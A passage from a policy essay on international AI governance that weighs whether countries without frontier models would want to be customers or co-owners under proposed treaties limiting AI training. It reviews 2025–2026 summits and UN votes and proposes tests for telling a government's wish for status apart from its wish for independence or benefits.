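In return, other countries would get protection from a danger that threatens everyone, and Scher and colleagues suggest adding security benefits and access to AI infrastructure. These countries would have little say, however. An executive council would set policy and appoint the head of the technical agency, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The council could admit more members or invite other countries to join its discussions without a vote. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who holds power and allows quick decisions. They leave the final membership to negotiation because they expect other powerful states to join only if the terms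 suit them.

### Customers and co-owners

The proposals would put a country without frontier models in very different positions.

| Position | Could a supplier cut it off? | Say over the rules | What it could take credit for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a central service | Yes | None | Nothing, since others can buy the same |
| Host of a licensed copy | Not easily, but the copy would go out of date | None | Adapting the model |
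| Recipient of revenue | Yes, if the payer broke its promise | None | Nothing |
| Founding co-owner | Less easily, because it holds part of the model | Votes, and a veto jointly with others | Part of the project |
| Member of a small governing council | No | A veto | Writing and enforcing the rules |

Buying a service doesn't show that a country has accomplished anything, so it cannot bring prestige in O'Neill's sense. Being a founder is closer to status, and the treaty would make that role public.

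The prestige a co-owner gained would depend on what the others thought it had contributed. Macmillan could call Polaris independent partly because Britain built the submarines and warheads itself. The Netherlands could make a similar claim about a joint AI project, since the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. A country that had only paid for its shares would find it harder to convince anyone that its scientists had built AGI.

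Co-ownership would also protect a country from losing access, because the country would hold votes and a piece of the encrypted model. A government could want it for that reason alone, so a demand for co-ownership does not prove that the government wants status.

### Why status could block an agreement

A limit on training would tend to preserve the order that existed when it took effect. The limits proposed by Scher and colleagues would bind the United States and China as well as other countries, but people could keep using older models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained above the limit by mid-2025. Countries that had not yet trained such a model would have missed their chance, much as India missed the NPT's deadline.

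A treaty could also make countries' ranks official. Forethought's draft names nine founders, and Scher and colleagues name two countries whose inspectors everyone else would have to satisfy. A government that joined on lesser terms would be publicly accepting a lower rank. India's objection to the NPT suggests that some governments would resent this even if the benefits were generous.

The countries leading in AI might refuse as well. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI under their treaty, and Washington could object whether it valued that lead for safety, profit or status.

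Still, a country that expects to fall further behind should prefer a freeze to a race, even if it cares only about its rank. For South Korea, a limit that halted American and Chinese progress would at least stop the gap from growing. The status objection is strongest for countries that expect to catch up. It is also untested, because no government has had to decide whether to sign such a treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for one does not yet exist.

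### What governments have asked for

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries and international organisations, including China and India, signed a statement whose first priority was wider access to AI. The United States and Britain did not sign.

The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced a declaration that the United States and China endorsed. According to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations supported it at first. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The non-binding text calls for humanity to share the benefits of AI and for countries to respect national sovereignty. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that some participants had hoped for more, including a credible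 way for middle powers to shape the technology.

At the United Nations, the General Assembly voted on 12 February 2026 to appoint 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI. The result was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The remaining 72 members did not vote. United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records the speeches:

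- The American delegate cited sovereignty and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.
- Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked for their "fair inclusion" in shaping how the world governs AI.
- China wanted the panel to treat building up countries' AI capacity as a core issue.
- Spain offered to host the panel's first meeting in person.

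UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the scientific panel on AI would let all member states take part "on an equal footing" whatever their technical capacity (WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026)). The United States voted against the panel, then endorsed the declaration in New Delhi nine days later. It was apparently willing to support shared benefits in a text that committed it to nothing, but not to give the UN a larger role.

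In July nearly 170 states attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that AI was too consequential for a few to shape (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). The following week 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos, signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The agreement lets China host the headquarters and makes Laos a founding member of an AI organisation, a title Laos could not get under Forethought's draft.

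At a Security Council session in September, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). She also warned that AI could reproduce the economic imbalances of earlier decades, so her complaint was about money as well as dignity. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the session, said that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN that year, up from five delegations four years earlier.

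### Do most states want rank?

Many governments may want income and safety far more than rank. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis of statements in Geneva, finds that governments disagreed about human rights and said little about which forum should handle risks to peace. The one recurring theme was universal access to AI technology, along with the ability to govern it. Shared benefits could satisfy much of that demand.

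Some of these statements may hide a wish for rank. But most developing countries have no realistic prospect of building a frontier model, and about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, so developing countries' governments probably don't care mainly about their place in an AI ranking.

Some of what looks like a demand for rank may also be a demand for control. Dennis and colleagues treat technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop and regulate technology according to its own values, as a separate reason for sharing benefits. Training and computing power could support self-determination even if every other country received the same. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) caution in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that the rivalry between the United States and China strongly affects how benefits spread. A recipient may therefore get what suits its supplier's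 strategy rather than what it asked for.

Governments that do want standing could seek it through hosting, as Spain's offer and the new organisation in Shanghai show, or through their countries' chips, safety testing or diplomacy. These might satisfy a government that wants respect in general, but they would do less for one like South Korea's, which wants a high rank in AI itself.

Restraint could also earn esteem, but only if other governments admired it, and none now disapproves of a national model. Under Forethought's draft, nearly every country would be in good standing without giving anything up, because few could have trained such a large model anyway. A norm of restraint would be more convincing if the leading countries followed it too. In that respect, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has a better foundation than the NPT.

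### What would show a preference for a weaker national model

A government that turns down guaranteed access to a model much better than its own may want status, but the refusal is good evidence of this only if the offer met the government's other needs. The offer would have to include a copy the government could run on its own computers, with reliable updates. The model would have to work at least as well as the national one in the country's languages and for its defence, and cost no more. The country's engineers and companies would also have to be no worse off.

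Varying the offer would reveal more than a single refusal:

| The government refuses | But accepts | What it probably wanted |
|---|---|---|
| A service run from abroad | A copy on its own computers | Independence |
| A copy | A copy with work for local engineers and companies | Industry and jobs |
| A copy with local work | The same, with its name on the project but no votes | Recognition |
| Its name on the project | The same, with votes | Influence over the rules |

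A government that refused all of these might be acting out of national pride, or might simply not believe the supplier.

Another test is to make the same offer to a rival. A government that wanted rank should then value the offer less, because it would no longer set the country apart. If the government wanted a useful model, the offer should keep its value unless the government feared what the rival would do with the model. A request to exclude the rival from a harmless benefit, such as the right to host a conference, would be stronger evidence that the government wanted rank, because fear could not explain it.

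Continued access is hard to guarantee in practice. American chip rules have changed repeatedly, and no government can bind its successors to keep sending updates. A country that kept its own weaker model might do so out of pride, or just because it knows how quickly the terms can change.
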